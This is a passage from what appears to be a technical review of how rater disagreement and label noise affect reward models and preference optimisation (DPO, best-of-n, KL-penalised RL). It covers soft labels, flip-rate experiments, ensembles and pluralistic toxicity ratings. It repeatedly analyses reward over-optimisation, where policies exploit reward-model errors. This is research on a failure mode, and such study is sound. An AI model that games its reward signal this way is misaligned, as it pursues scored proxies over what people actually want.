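For each of 150 comparisons, three people estimated how many of ten people would prefer each answer, and the researchers compared the average estimate with the reward model's prediction. On the 106 prompts with several acceptable answers, the correlation rose from 0.57 to 0.63, and the average error in the predicted vote share fell from 0.26 to 0.23. On prompts with one correct answer, the correlation stayed at 0.80. The gains and the sample are both small, and the benchmark consists of guesses about other people's votes. The ten training votes also come from a single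 model, so they partly measure its inconsistency rather than differences between people.

### One random vote or the whole split?

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) come closest to comparing accidental and deliberate softening, in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*. They used a large reward model to assign a vote share to each of about 80,000 comparisons. They then trained smaller reward models on the exact share, on the share rounded at random to one of five or three levels, or on a single random vote. The single-vote labels resemble an ordinary preference dataset with one rater per comparison. All four kinds of label have the same average, and each result is the mean of five runs.

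| Training label | RewardBench accuracy, Llama 1B | RewardBench accuracy, Gemma 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Exact vote share | 81.9% | 87.0% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| One random vote | 76.7% | 82.4% |

On comparisons like those in training, the type of label hardly mattered. The Llama model's loss against the true vote shares was 0.571 after training on exact shares and 0.574 after training on single votes, so single random votes softened its predictions almost as well as deliberate soft labels. But on RewardBench, a standard reward-model test whose prompts differ from the training data, single votes lowered accuracy by about five percentage points.

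Human vote shares might not help as much. The large reward model led the RewardBench rankings at the time, and its exact shares contained more information about what it had learned than single votes could. Estimating a human vote share also takes many raters, and a developer could spend the same money on single votes for many more comparisons.

In a second experiment by Liu and colleagues, including a modest share of ties among the labels removed most of the overconfidence without reducing accuracy. The experiment kept the number of comparisons at 32,768 and varied the share of ties, for which the target is one half. Without ties, the Gemma model chose the right answer 94% of the time on familiar data, but its probabilities were so extreme that its loss was 6.48. Always predicting an even split would have given a loss of 0.69. With 25% ties, the loss fell to 0.60 and RewardBench accuracy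 rose slightly, from 83.2% to 84.9%. For the Llama model, the loss fell from 1.04 to 0.33 and accuracy barely changed.

Most raters can't report a vote share, but many datasets ask them how much better the preferred answer is. Liu and colleagues suggest telling raters that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer that answer. This works only if raters' judgements match the population's on average, an assumption the paper calls the wisdom of the crowd. A rater who feels strongly about an answer that divides opinion would break it.

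### A comparison from 2026

The methods from 2023 and 2024 were mostly tested against DPO or ordinary reward models, and seldom against one another. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of using raters' grades, such as "slightly better" or "significantly better". They trained reward models from three language models with seven or eight billion parameters, each on HelpSteer2 and on its successor, HelpSteer3.

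The margin method requires a larger score gap for a stronger preference. The scaled method gives stronger preferences more weight in the loss. Soft labels turn the grades into fixed targets, such as 0.95 for the strongest and 0.65 for the weakest. The paper's own method, ordinal regression, learns thresholds that divide the range of score gaps into grades. If a grade covers the gaps between thresholds a and b, its predicted probability for a pair with score gap s is σ(b − s) − σ(a − s). Training raises the probability of the grade that the rater chose.

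| Method | Mean RewardBench score over the six combinations |
|---|---|
| Soft labels | 73.8% |
| Margins | 75.4% |
| Scaled loss | 76.8% |
| Ordinal regression, symmetric thresholds | 78.5% |

Soft labels had the lowest average of these four methods. They came last on four of the six combinations but first on one. Ordinal regression came first on only three. Each combination had a single run, so some of these differences may be chance.

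Although the soft-label model was worse at picking the preferred response, its scores kept more information about the strength of preferences than those of the margin and scaled-loss models. Afsharrad and colleagues fitted thresholds to finished reward models' scores to see how well the scores predicted raters' grades. The predictions were off by an average of 1.7 grades for soft labels, 2.2 for margins and 2.7 for the scaled loss. Ordinal regression, which learns scores and thresholds together, was off by 1.1.

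Graded labels alone do not limit scores. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if a model places every training comparison in the right grade, multiplying all scores and thresholds by the same number above 1 always lowers the loss. They therefore add a penalty on large thresholds. With this penalty, ordinal regression made 282 errors on RewardBench, compared with 433 for an ordinary reward model. The average gap in favour of the wrong answer fell from 3.8 to 0.5.

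The fall in the number of errors is a real gain in accuracy. The smaller gaps are harder to interpret, because the penalty also keeps the correct gaps small. If all gaps shrank in the same proportion, a developer who lowered β to match would get the confident errors back. The useful measure would be the size of the wrong gaps relative to the correct ones.

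## Does added label noise make a policy harder or easier to over-optimise?

Researchers have tested this by deliberately reversing some labels and then optimising against the resulting reward model. In most of these experiments, noise either causes over-optimisation or lowers the quality of the trained policy. Noise does make the reward model's scores smaller, so a policy trained with a KL penalty changes more slowly, but strong optimisation magnifies the errors that noise also introduces.

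### Smaller scores and less accurate scores

Write the score that a reward model gives an answer as

score = a · (true quality) + error

Flipped labels lower *a* because they shrink the majority's lead in the recorded votes. A flip rate of 25%, for example, halves that lead. The error does not shrink, so it becomes larger relative to the part of the score that reflects quality.

The effect is easiest to see in best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from the reference policy and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. Only the ranking matters, so halving every score doesn't affect which answer is kept. Halving a while the error stays the same changes the ranking and makes the selected answer worse on average.

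Suppose that true quality and error are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations of 1 and s. The expected quality of the selected answer is then a/√(a² + s²) times what a perfect judge would achieve. For a KL-penalised policy, the closed-form solution gives

gain in true quality = a/β

KL divergence = (a² + s²)/(2β²)

and eliminating β leaves

gain in true quality = a/√(a² + s²) · √(2 · KL divergence)

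The same fraction appears in both cases. The table starts from a reward model trained on clean labels, with a = 1 and s = 0.5.

| Scores | Best of 16 | Best of 1,024 | Gain at β = 0.5 | KL divergence at β = 0.5 | Gain at a KL divergence of 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean labels | 1.58 | 2.91 | 2.00 | 2.50 | 2.00 |
| Clean labels, every score halved | 1.58 | 2.91 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 2.00 |
| Noisy labels (a halved, same error) | 1.25 | 2.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.58 |

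If β stays fixed, the policy moves less as the labels get noisier, which a developer may mistake for protection. Doubling β with clean labels gives the same gain and moves the policy even less. At equal distance from the reference policy, noisy labels give about a fifth less quality.

Errors of this kind slow the gains but never make true quality fall. True quality falls only when errors are concentrated among the highest-scoring answers. Suppose one answer in 500 has a fault that always earns it the reward model's top score, although its true quality is −2. Sixteen samples include such an answer 3% of the time, and 1,024 samples include one 87% of the time. If the clean-label model in the table scores all the other answers, average quality is 1.5 at n = 16 and 1.6 at n = 64, but −1.4 at n = 1,024.

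Flipped labels can produce such overrated answers. Suppose a dataset compares a rare, bad kind of answer with good ones only three times. With clean labels, it loses all three comparisons. With random flips, the chance that at least two of the three labels favour it is 8% at a flip rate of 17.5%, 16% at 25% and 28% at 35%. If the data contain many rare kinds of answer, the reward model will probably overrate some of them, and a large n makes it likely that one of these wins.

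### Best-of-n with flipped labels

In AlpacaFarm, Dubois and colleagues sampled pairs of answers from a seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model and had a pool of 13 AI raters label them. They then trained reward models with 0%, 17.5%, 25% or 35% of the labels flipped, and measured how often the best-of-n answer beat an answer from an older OpenAI model. Over-optimisation, where the win rate rose with n and then fell, first appeared at a flip rate of 25%. The effect generally grew as the flip rate increased.

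The researchers also tested label flips separately from differences between raters. Without flips, the win rate kept rising with n, whether the labels came from a single GPT-4 prompt or from all 13 raters. Flips alone seemed enough to cause over-optimisation, and the effect was strongest when the researchers combined flips with varied raters.

Best-of-n ignores the size of the scores, so these tests measure only the loss of accuracy. They can't show whether smaller scores would restrain a policy trained under a KL penalty.

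The simulated noise also differs from human disagreement. A label from the pool with 25% flips differed from the majority of three others 43% of the time, compared with about 34% for people. With 17.5% flips, the rate would be about 39% if all comparisons were equally hard. That is still more disagreement than people show, yet policies trained with 17.5% flips did not over-optimise, while policies trained on human labels did. The amount of disagreement therefore can't be the whole explanation. People may also share biases that random flips don't imitate, such as a preference for longer answers. The human raters chose the longer answer 62% of the time.

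Human judges also compared policies trained with PPO on different labels. The policy trained on the noisy pool won 43% of the time against the OpenAI model, about the same as the model before preference training (44%). A policy trained on the single GPT-4 rater won 50%. These two sets of labels differ in more than the flips, so noise may not explain the whole gap. A policy trained on human labels won 55%, even though people disagree with each other far more than GPT-4 does with itself. The human labels evidently contained information about human preferences that outweighed the extra noise.

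Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) ran a second matched test in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, using a method introduced by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton. In this method, a large "gold" reward model replaces human judgement. It labels the training data for smaller reward models and later measures the true quality of the optimised answers. Their gold model had seven billion parameters, and they trained smaller models on its labels, either unchanged or with 25% of them reversed. Training made five passes over the data, which gave the models a chance to memorise the wrong labels.

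The main aim was to test groups of five reward models. One method averaged the five scores, another used the lowest, and a third subtracted a penalty when the models disagreed. With clean labels, none over-optimised, even when the best-of-n search covered 12,500 answers. With noisy labels, averaging over-optimised, but the two more cautious methods did not.

Coste and colleagues point out that an average can still be too high if one model greatly overrates an answer. The five models also learned from the same flipped labels and differed only in their random starting values and the order of the data. Where a flipped label misled all five in the same way, averaging could not remove the error. Using a group of reward models instead of one improved final quality by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. These percentages have different baselines, but they suggest that single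 models made more correctable errors when the labels were noisy.

### Training a policy on noisy comparisons

Noise is more likely to act as a safeguard when there is a KL penalty, because smaller reward scores then move the policy less. Coste and colleagues also ran PPO against their reward models. With noisy labels and a single reward model, they needed a β of 0.2 to eliminate over-optimisation, which considerably reduced final quality. The two conservative ensemble methods needed a β of only 0.01.

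For single reward models, a KL penalty weight (β) of 0.01 gave the best final quality with both clean and noisy labels. If noise mainly acted as an extra KL penalty, noisy labels should have worked best with a smaller β than clean ones. The experiments may have covered too few values to detect a small difference, but they give no evidence that noise replaced part of the penalty.

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) studied how the flip rate affects DPO in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*. They trained a policy with 770 million parameters to summarise Reddit posts and another to hold helpful conversations. They used a gold reward model with 11 billion parameters to produce the correct labels and to measure how often the trained policy's answer beat the reference policy's. They raised the noise rate in steps from 5% to 50% and repeated each run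 five to ten times.

| Noise rate | Effect on the win rate |
|---|---|
| Below 30% | Each 10 points of noise cost less than 10 points |
| Above 40% | Each 10 points of noise cost 20 to 30 points |
| 45% | Still above 50% |
| 50% (random labels) | Below 50% |

The test compared three kinds of noise. One reversed labels at random, one mislabelled pairs more often when the two answers were close in quality, and one added random errors to the gold model's scores. At the same noise rate, all three did about the same harm. This counts against the idea that disagreement is safe when it falls mainly on close comparisons. Even so, a policy trained on labels with mistakes mostly in close comparisons and one trained on labels with random mistakes could reach the same win rate for different reasons.

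Gao and colleagues also tried two standard forms of regularisation. Increasing β generally did not help and sometimes made the results worse. Increasing dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, clearly made them worse.

The DPO formula may explain why a larger β did not help. The experiments normally used β = 0.5. If the model averages over random flips, training can multiply the policy's odds by 16 at a flip rate of 20%, but by only 1.5 at 45%. Much of the fall in the win rate towards 50% may therefore occur because the policy hardly changes, and a larger β makes it change even less. With completely random labels, though, the win rate fell below 50%, so fitting the noise also did some damage.

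Removing doubtful comparisons worked better than regularisation. For noise that depended on the answers, Gao and colleagues kept only comparisons on which the gold model predicted at least an 80% vote for one answer. This removed more than half the data but consistently raised the win rate. Filtering did not help against random flips, which are equally common in clear and close comparisons. The gold model defines the right answer in these experiments, so a real developer would have to estimate confidence with a less reliable model.

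A larger β did help in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025). In that study, a two-billion-parameter model supervised a seven-billion-parameter one on grade-school maths problems. The smaller model wrote the example solutions for the first stage of training, then chose between the larger model's answers. For comparison, the researchers also used perfect feedback based on the correct solutions, and an equal mixture of perfect feedback and the smaller model's choices.

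With perfect feedback, a smaller β gave better results after four rounds of DPO. As the feedback got worse, a small β began to lower accuracy, and only a narrow range of larger values improved it. But these larger values kept the policy from moving far enough to unlearn the mistakes in the small model's example solutions. Ye and colleagues got better results by using the same comparisons to replace bad example solutions, then retraining from scratch.

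The two studies probably reach different results because their label errors differ. Random flips favour no particular kind of answer, so on average they weaken the training signal. A small model repeats the same kinds of mistake, which pushes the policy in the wrong direction. A larger β limits the damage.

Time pressure on human raters gave a milder version of the same result. Ye and colleagues asked people to spend 30 to 60 seconds on each of 1,000 comparisons of general instructions. DPO with a small β improved quickly and then levelled off, while a large β produced slow improvement. The researchers suspect over-optimisation, but a plateau is weaker evidence of it than a fall in quality would be.

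### Can more comparisons make up for noise?

If flips add random error, enough data should remove most of it. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, prove a version of this for DPO, IPO and related methods after a limited number of training steps. Their model assumes that prompts fall into two groups with opposite correct answers, and that the language model represents each group as a cluster of points. With N comparisons, the error rate on new comparisons stays close to zero as long as the flip rate is below roughly

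1/2 − C · √(ln N/N)

where C is larger when the points in each cluster are more spread out. As in the earlier case of finding the more popular of two options, the number of labels needed grows with 1/(1 − 2ε)². Raising the flip rate from 25% to 45% therefore calls for about 25 times as many comparisons.

Im and Li checked this by training an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on statements that express particular attitudes. When the model's internal representations of the two groups of statements were far apart, its accuracy began to fall only when the flip rate was high. For statements about wanting to remove safety precautions, the representations were closer together and accuracy began to fall at a much lower flip rate.

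These results help explain why moderate noise often seems harmless. But accuracy on new comparisons from the same source is an easy test for a reward model. Best-of-1,024 depends on how the model scores roughly the top thousandth of answers, and a model can do well on ordinary comparisons while badly overrating a few unusual answers. Im and Li's guarantee doesn't cover the answers that a policy produces after heavy optimisation.

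The newest matched test, in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, does measure quality under heavy optimisation, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge. The researchers took 1,000 prompts from a public dataset of real conversations and sampled 600 answers to each from a four-billion-parameter model. They split each prompt's answers into 300 separate pairs, giving 300,000 comparisons in total. In the clean arm, they always labelled the answer that the judge scored higher as the better one. The noisy arm used the random Bradley–Terry labels described earlier, about a third of which differed from the clean ones.

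This noise resembles human disagreement more than random flips do, because labels change more often on close comparisons than on clear ones. Two labels drawn this way would agree on 55% to 66% of comparisons, depending on how much the vote shares vary. Labels in the noisy arm would therefore disagree about as often as those in Anthropic's early data, where agreement was 63%, or more often.

For each model size, both arms used the same starting weights, the same comparisons in the same order, and the same test answers. The reward models had 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters and were trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons in a single pass. The test covered 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each. For each reward model, the researchers found the n at which best-of-n reached its highest true quality. They then repeated the analysis with the closed-form KL-penalised policy, which they approximated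 by reweighting the sampled answers.

The paper's theory limits the gain in true quality to

σ · √(2 · min(K, ln(1 + 2fM)))

Here σ is the standard deviation of true quality, K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and f is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the reference policy can't raise this limit. Only more comparisons can, and doubling the part of the limit that depends on the data requires raising M to roughly the fourth power.

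Noise affects how closely a method can approach this upper limit with a given amount of data, but not the limit itself. In the proof, the loss due to noise tends to zero as each answer appears in more comparisons. In the experiment, each answer appeared in only one pair, so the noise could average out only through similarities that the reward model found among different answers.

The next table shows how well the predicted square-root-of-logarithm curve fits the best quality reached at each data size. An R² of 1 is a perfect fit.

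| Reward model | Optimisation | R², clean labels | R², noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | Best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.951 |
| 0.6 billion parameters | KL-penalised | 0.991 | 0.947 |
| 1.7 billion parameters | Best-of-n | 0.989 | 0.963 |
| 1.7 billion parameters | KL-penalised | 0.989 | 0.953 |

Quality continued to improve with more data even though a third of the labels had changed. This is good evidence that reward models can learn from heavily contested comparisons, but not that the disagreement protects them, because two curves can have the same shape, which is what R² describes, while one lies well below the other. The analysis also uses the best n for each reward model, which the researchers could find because they had the judge's true scores. A developer without those scores might continue past the peak, where over-optimisation reduces quality.

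### When noise seems to help

Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, report that wrong labels had a "regularizing effect". Each of their labels records which of two ordinary comparisons has the stronger preference. For example, a rater might prefer A to B slightly but C to D strongly. Training then raises the score gap between C and D above the model's current gap between A and B. Flipping such a label changes which comparison gets the larger gap but never reverses the preference for A over B or C over D.

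The researchers trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model in two ways, one matching every comparison with the same number of weaker ones and the other pairing comparisons at random. They then randomly flipped 10%, 30% or 50% of the strength labels. The first version became slightly more accurate at predicting preferences and the second slightly less, but the quality of the answers, measured by win rate, fell for both.

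At a 50% flip rate the strength labels contain no information, yet the first version predicted preferences slightly better with them than with correct labels. Chittepu and colleagues therefore suspect that its accuracy came mainly from how they had paired the comparisons. They think the wrong labels reduced overfitting to weak preferences, which were very common in that version's data.

A second test flipped labels more often when the two preferences were about equally strong. A temperature parameter set the amount of noise, as in the simulated raters described earlier.

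| Measure | Temperature 1 | Temperature 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, matched with weaker comparisons | 80.6% | 84.3% |
| Accuracy, random pairing | 67.2% | 69.5% |
| Win rate, matched with weaker comparisons | 56% | 56% |
| Win rate, random pairing | 56% | 59% |

These results are the most favourable to noise among the experiments here, and they fit the idea that uncertainty about close cases does little harm, but the gains in win rate are small. At a temperature of 16, a label for two preferences whose strengths differ by four points is right only 56% of the time, so many labels must have been close to coin tosses. Pure coin tosses lowered the win rate in the first test, so the small rise in the second is hard to explain as a benefit of noise.

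Disagreement between people can help optimisation in another way, if the system knows who holds which preference. In *To Go Far, Go Together*, Kim and Choi (2026) trained simulated robots to move in ways that different users liked. Each user had a separate reward model, and some of these were hard to optimise from the starting policy, for instance because the user wanted a very different speed. Kim and Choi first trained policies for users who were easier to satisfy, then used these as starting points for the others. Average satisfaction was 1.2 to 2.1 times that of the best competing method.

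A standard preference dataset cannot provide this benefit because it merges everyone's labels into one reward model. The differences between users helped because the method kept them separate instead of treating them as noise. A split vote on the laptop question shows only that A is more popular than B, and provides no intermediate goal for learning to produce B.

Kim and Choi also tested what happens when the simulated users make mistakes. Under ordinary training with one reward model per user, the mistakes had an inconsistent effect on satisfaction. On one task with a hopping robot, they raised average satisfaction from 0.25 to 0.31 with 12 users but lowered it from 0.31 to 0.24 with 100 users. On most of the other tasks, they lowered it or made little difference.

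### Accurate reward models and good policies

A moderate amount of label noise might also be useful if it lowers the reward model's accuracy. *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024) reports that language models performed best when their reward models were only moderately accurate. It also reports that training with these reward models was more balanced and stable, judging by the KL divergence.

A reward model's accuracy is usually measured as the share of comparisons in which it scores the preferred answer higher. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) argues that accuracy alone cannot show how well a reward model will train a policy. Kim and Choi summarise the result as follows: a reward model can rank every pair correctly and still make optimisation very slow because its scores differ too little between answers.

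A policy with two kinds of answer shows how this can happen. If q is the probability of the better kind, the reward pushes the policy's log-odds with a force of

q(1 − q) · (score gap)

A reward model with a gap of 0.01 ranks the two kinds correctly, but the policy learns from it 100 times more slowly than from one with a gap of 1. In a fixed number of steps, a less accurate reward model with larger gaps could easily produce a better policy.

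This argument gives little support to noisy labels, because noise lowers accuracy as well as shrinking the gaps between rewards. Smaller gaps make the policy change more slowly, which can look like protection from over-optimisation in a short training run. A developer can get the same slowdown by lowering the learning rate, without adding errors. Some forms of GRPO rescale the rewards, which removes the slowdown but leaves the errors.

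Accuracy can also mislead because it counts close comparisons as heavily as clear ones. In Chittepu and colleagues' tests without added noise, the version that matched each comparison with weaker ones predicted 80.0% of preferences correctly, compared with 71.1% for the version that used random pairing. But its answers beat those of ordinary DPO only 57.8% of the time, compared with 62.4% for random pairing. It had become better at predicting weak preferences and worse at predicting strong ones, where mistakes matter more.

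The harm from lower accuracy therefore depends on which comparisons the reward model gets wrong. Choosing at random between nearly equal answers lowers accuracy but has little effect on quality, since either answer would do. A reward model trained on randomly flipped labels can also misjudge clearly bad answers. In AlpacaFarm, this kind of noise was enough to turn a rising win rate into a falling one.

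## Do models trained on unanimous comparisons behave differently from models trained on contested ones?

Training models on ratings from people who really disagreed, with the disagreement either kept or removed, is a more direct test than reversing labels, which only imitates disagreement. In one large experiment, models trained on every rating were much less toxic than models trained only on the unanimous ones. But the unanimous set was also far smaller, which weakens the result as evidence about disagreement.

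### Five ways to handle the same ratings

For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a chatbot's answers to prompts about gender. Each person rated five answers from a pool of 1,761. Every answer had at least two raters, and the average was 3.1. The answers came from a seven-billion-parameter model without safety filtering. Some of its instructions were to answer as an empathetic person, others as someone who believes in patriarchy.

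Raters used a five-point scale, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", to judge whether each answer was toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful, threatening or an attack on a group. They judged four other qualities the same way, including helpfulness and emotional awareness, and gave 27,375 ratings in total, 5,475 of them for toxicity. The researchers dropped about a quarter of their recruits for failing attention checks, finishing too quickly or giving suspiciously uniform ratings, so careless mistakes probably explain less of the disagreement here than in most datasets.

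The researchers then used DPO to train seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, all "uncensored" versions without the usual safety training. They prepared the ratings in five ways, each time forming comparisons by pairing a better-rated answer with a worse-rated one. GPT-4o-mini scored the toxicity of the trained models' answers from 0 to 1. The table gives the average change in this score from before DPO training.

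| Training data | Treatment of the ratings | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| All ratings | Keep every rating separately | −0.242 |
| Averages | Take the mean and round it to the nearest point on the scale | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | Take the most common rating and break ties at random | −0.158 |
| Random selection | Keep one rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Full consensus | Keep only answers that all raters rated identically | −0.039 |

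Keeping all ratings reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did, and about six times as much as full consensus did. Ali and colleagues conclude that the rater disagreement developers treat as noise may be an essential safety signal.

### More disagreement or more data?

Keeping only the answers that all raters agreed on removes most of the data. Raters differed on 85.3% of answers on average, ranging from 84.5% to 86.2% depending on which quality they were judging. That leaves roughly 240 to 270 answers with a unanimous toxicity rating, compared with 5,475 ratings in the full set. The paper doesn't report the exact number, only that consensus leaves fewer examples.

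The number of training comparisons may have fallen further, because DPO needs two answers to the same prompt. If each answer has a 15% chance of being unanimous, independently of the other, only about 2% of comparisons keep both answers. The unanimous answers are probably also unusual. Even "agree" and "strongly agree" count as different ratings, so identical ratings are most likely for answers that are plainly harmless or plainly vile.

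The consensus models may therefore have hardly changed. On 1,000 questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, four of the seven models stayed within half a point of their starting accuracy, as one would expect after very little training. But Qwen3-14B lost 5.5 points, the largest change in any of the study's runs, so it did change, perhaps by overfitting a small dataset.

Averaging, majority voting and random selection make a fairer comparison because all three start from the same 1,761 answers and give each answer one rating. Averaging reduced toxicity 45% more than majority voting. But averaging doesn't preserve the kind of disagreement that the safeguard claim depends on. Once each answer has a single rating, the same two answers can't appear with conflicting labels, and DPO trains on an ordinary hard label. The averaged data still did almost as well as the full set.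 Conflicting labels can explain at most the remaining difference of 0.013, and some of that may come from the full set having three times as many ratings.

A likelier explanation is that averages are more accurate. Ali and colleagues measured agreement on toxicity with Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected scale like kappa, and found 0.38 among women and 0.38 among men. If 0.38 is roughly the reliability of a single rating, a standard formula gives the reliability of an average of three as

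3 × 0.38/(1 + 2 × 0.38) ≈ 0.65

Majority voting gains much less from the extra raters. When two raters differ, or three give three different ratings, no rating has a majority and the method picks one at random. This must have happened often with about three raters per answer and five possible ratings. That would explain why majority voting did barely better than random selection.

Averaging also lets a single dissenting rating affect the result. Suppose three raters score one answer 1, 1 and 5 for toxicity, and another 1, 1 and 1. Majority voting gives both answers a 1, so the pair provides no preference to train on. The averages round to 2 and 1, which makes the second answer preferable. On a safety question, the one rater who noticed an insult may well be right. If so, the minority rating helps because it contains information about the answer, not because it makes the training target less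 certain.

Another comparison in the study fits this reading. When the researchers kept all the ratings except the neutral ones and reduced the scale to "agree" or "disagree", toxicity fell by 0.198, more than with majority votes on the full scale. Having several raters' judgements seems to have mattered more than having a finer scale.

The researchers also compared groups that contributed equal numbers of ratings. Men's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were 18% lower than women's, and models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. Part of the disagreement therefore reflects real differences between groups, which affect the policy even when the amount of data is the same.

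These results don't measure confidence, because the trained models answered at temperature 0, always choosing the most probable next token. A model that only slightly favored one answer would give the same output as a model that was nearly certain of it.

The models trained on all the ratings moved furthest from their starting points, at least in toxicity. If disagreement limited how much training changes a model, they should have stayed closest. The change was an improvement only because the starting models were toxic, and a strong limit would have kept them that way.

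### Selecting labels and weighting raters

Other experiments have improved results by reducing the influence of doubtful labels. Gao, Alon and Metzler raised win rates by filtering out more than half of a dataset with simulated noise. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) reports a similar gain without simulated noise. A 125-million-parameter model labelled comparisons from HH-RLHF, and a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on the labels the smaller model was most confident about. The next table gives the larger model's "gold reward accuracy", a measure based on a separate reward model.

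| Training labels | Harmlessness data | Helpfulness data | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most confident 30% | 72.3% | 70.1% | 67.7% |
| Most confident 50% | 67.9% | 68.0% | 67.5% |
| All of the small model's labels | 67.4% | 66.8% | 65.9% |
| Human labels | 66.2% | 66.4% | 64.4% |

Here the smallest dataset gave the best results, so selecting clear cases doesn't have to hurt results when enough of them remain. That makes lack of data a more plausible explanation for the poor results of full consensus in Ali and colleagues' experiment. But the small model's confidence is a poor substitute for agreement among people, because a single model can have high confidence on a comparison that would split a group of raters.

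*RE-PO* (2025) keeps the comparisons but estimates how reliable each rater is and gives less weight to those who seem unreliable. On MultiPref, it estimated that most raters were reliable and reduced the weight of a sizeable minority. The paper also tested the method on AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of a reference model. Using RE-PO instead of ordinary DPO raised the length-corrected win rate from 36.7% to 41.1% for Llama-3-8B and from 28.8% to 31.8% for Mistral-7B.

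Both methods had access to the same dataset, so dataset size can't explain the gain. Reducing the influence of some of the dissent improved the answers, at least by the AI judge's ratings. Those ratings may favor the majority's tastes, though, in which case a policy that has learned those tastes more thoroughly would score higher without being better for everyone. Win rates also don't measure how widely a policy spreads its probability.

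### Reward models on contested comparisons

Reward models provide more direct evidence about confidence. Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley–Terry reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, either merging each comparison's labels into one or keeping every rater's label as a separate training example. They measured how strongly each model favoured the answer it scored higher, on a scale from 0.5 (indifference) to 1 (certainty).

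| Test comparisons | MultiPref, merged | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, merged | HelpSteer2, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rater opposed the winner | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Most raters called a tie | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Contested | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Contested, with strong preferences on both sides | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

Keeping all the labels made the reward models less extreme, as the safeguard claim requires. On MultiPref, the score gap implied by the average probabilities shrank from about 1.4 to 0.7 on contested comparisons. But it shrank almost as much, from 1.3 to 0.7, on comparisons where no rater had opposed the winner. In the closed-form solution, shrinking the gap this much has nearly the same effect as raising β from 0.1 to 0.2.

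The softening therefore affected the wrong comparisons. A prediction of 0.66 is reasonable when four raters split evenly or three to one, but too low when they all agree. The reward model seems to have averaged the disagreement over comparisons that looked alike, much as the rigid model in the cat example spread its wrong labels across all the photographs.

HelpSteer2 gives the claim slightly more support. The reward model trained on all labels had slightly weaker preferences on contested comparisons than on agreed ones. Zhang and colleagues also trained reward models that predict each answer's score on a five-point scale. The gap between the two predicted scores was about 15% smaller on contested comparisons than on agreed ones when the model was trained on all labels, and 13% smaller when it was trained on merged labels. These differences are modest, and each group contains only 69 to 298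 comparisons.

On MultiPref, the models were most decisive where raters held strong and opposite views, probably because the two answers in those comparisons differ in obvious ways. One may be far longer than the other, or one may comply while the other refuses. A reward model can easily detect these differences, but its single score can only count them for or against an answer. Two answers that raters call tied usually look alike, so their scores are close.

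Keeping every label instead of merging them makes the policy less confident on contested comparisons, but it remains very confident. With β = 0.1 and even reference odds, the average gap on contested MultiPref comparisons gives the favoured answer odds of roughly 900,000 to 1 after merging. Keeping every label lowers the odds to about 900 to 1, which still gives that answer 99.9% of the probability.

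### Predicting a spread of scores

A single score can't distinguish an answer that everyone finds mediocre from one that half of people love and half hate. Methods that predict a range of scores are meant to record the difference. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) developed one of the first for language models in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They begin with "hidden context", meaning anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't available to the reward model, including the rater's identity, income, mood and instructions.

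Given unlimited data on random pairs, ordinary preference learning provably ranks options by their Borda count, a measure from voting theory that gives each option's average probability of winning against the others. If random errors follow the same pattern for every option, this ranking matches the ranking by average value to raters. If raters have different values, the two rankings can differ, and no method can always recover average value from comparisons alone.

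A test with artificial data, using options numbered from 0 to 1, shows how differently a model can score contested and undisputed options. Below 0.8, an option is worth its number to everyone. From 0.8 upwards, it is worth twice its number in half of all contexts and nothing in the other half. Option 0.9 is therefore worth 0.9 on average, more than option 0.79. But option 0.79 wins 89% of its comparisons, while option 0.9 wins only 50%, the same as an undisputed option worth 0.4. Ordinary preference learning gave scores that ranked the options roughly by win rate.

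In this example, disagreement acts as an unplanned safeguard because the reward model gives low scores to options that would be worthless to half of the people. This safeguard works only if raters compare each option with many others. The laptop prompt has only two answers, so the one with more votes gets the higher score.

The same mechanism can also hurt a minority. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. The chatbot therefore learns to leave the grant out. This benefits the majority very little, but it deprives low-income students of information that could decide whether they can afford college.

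Distributional preference learning gives each answer a mean score μ and a standard deviation σ. The predicted share of people who prefer A to B is then

Φ((μ_A − μ_B)/√(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A close vote can now have two explanations, since the means may be similar or the standard deviations large. More data will not shrink σ to zero, because it measures variation between contexts and not a shortage of data. A second version of the method predicts a probability for each of several fixed scores instead.

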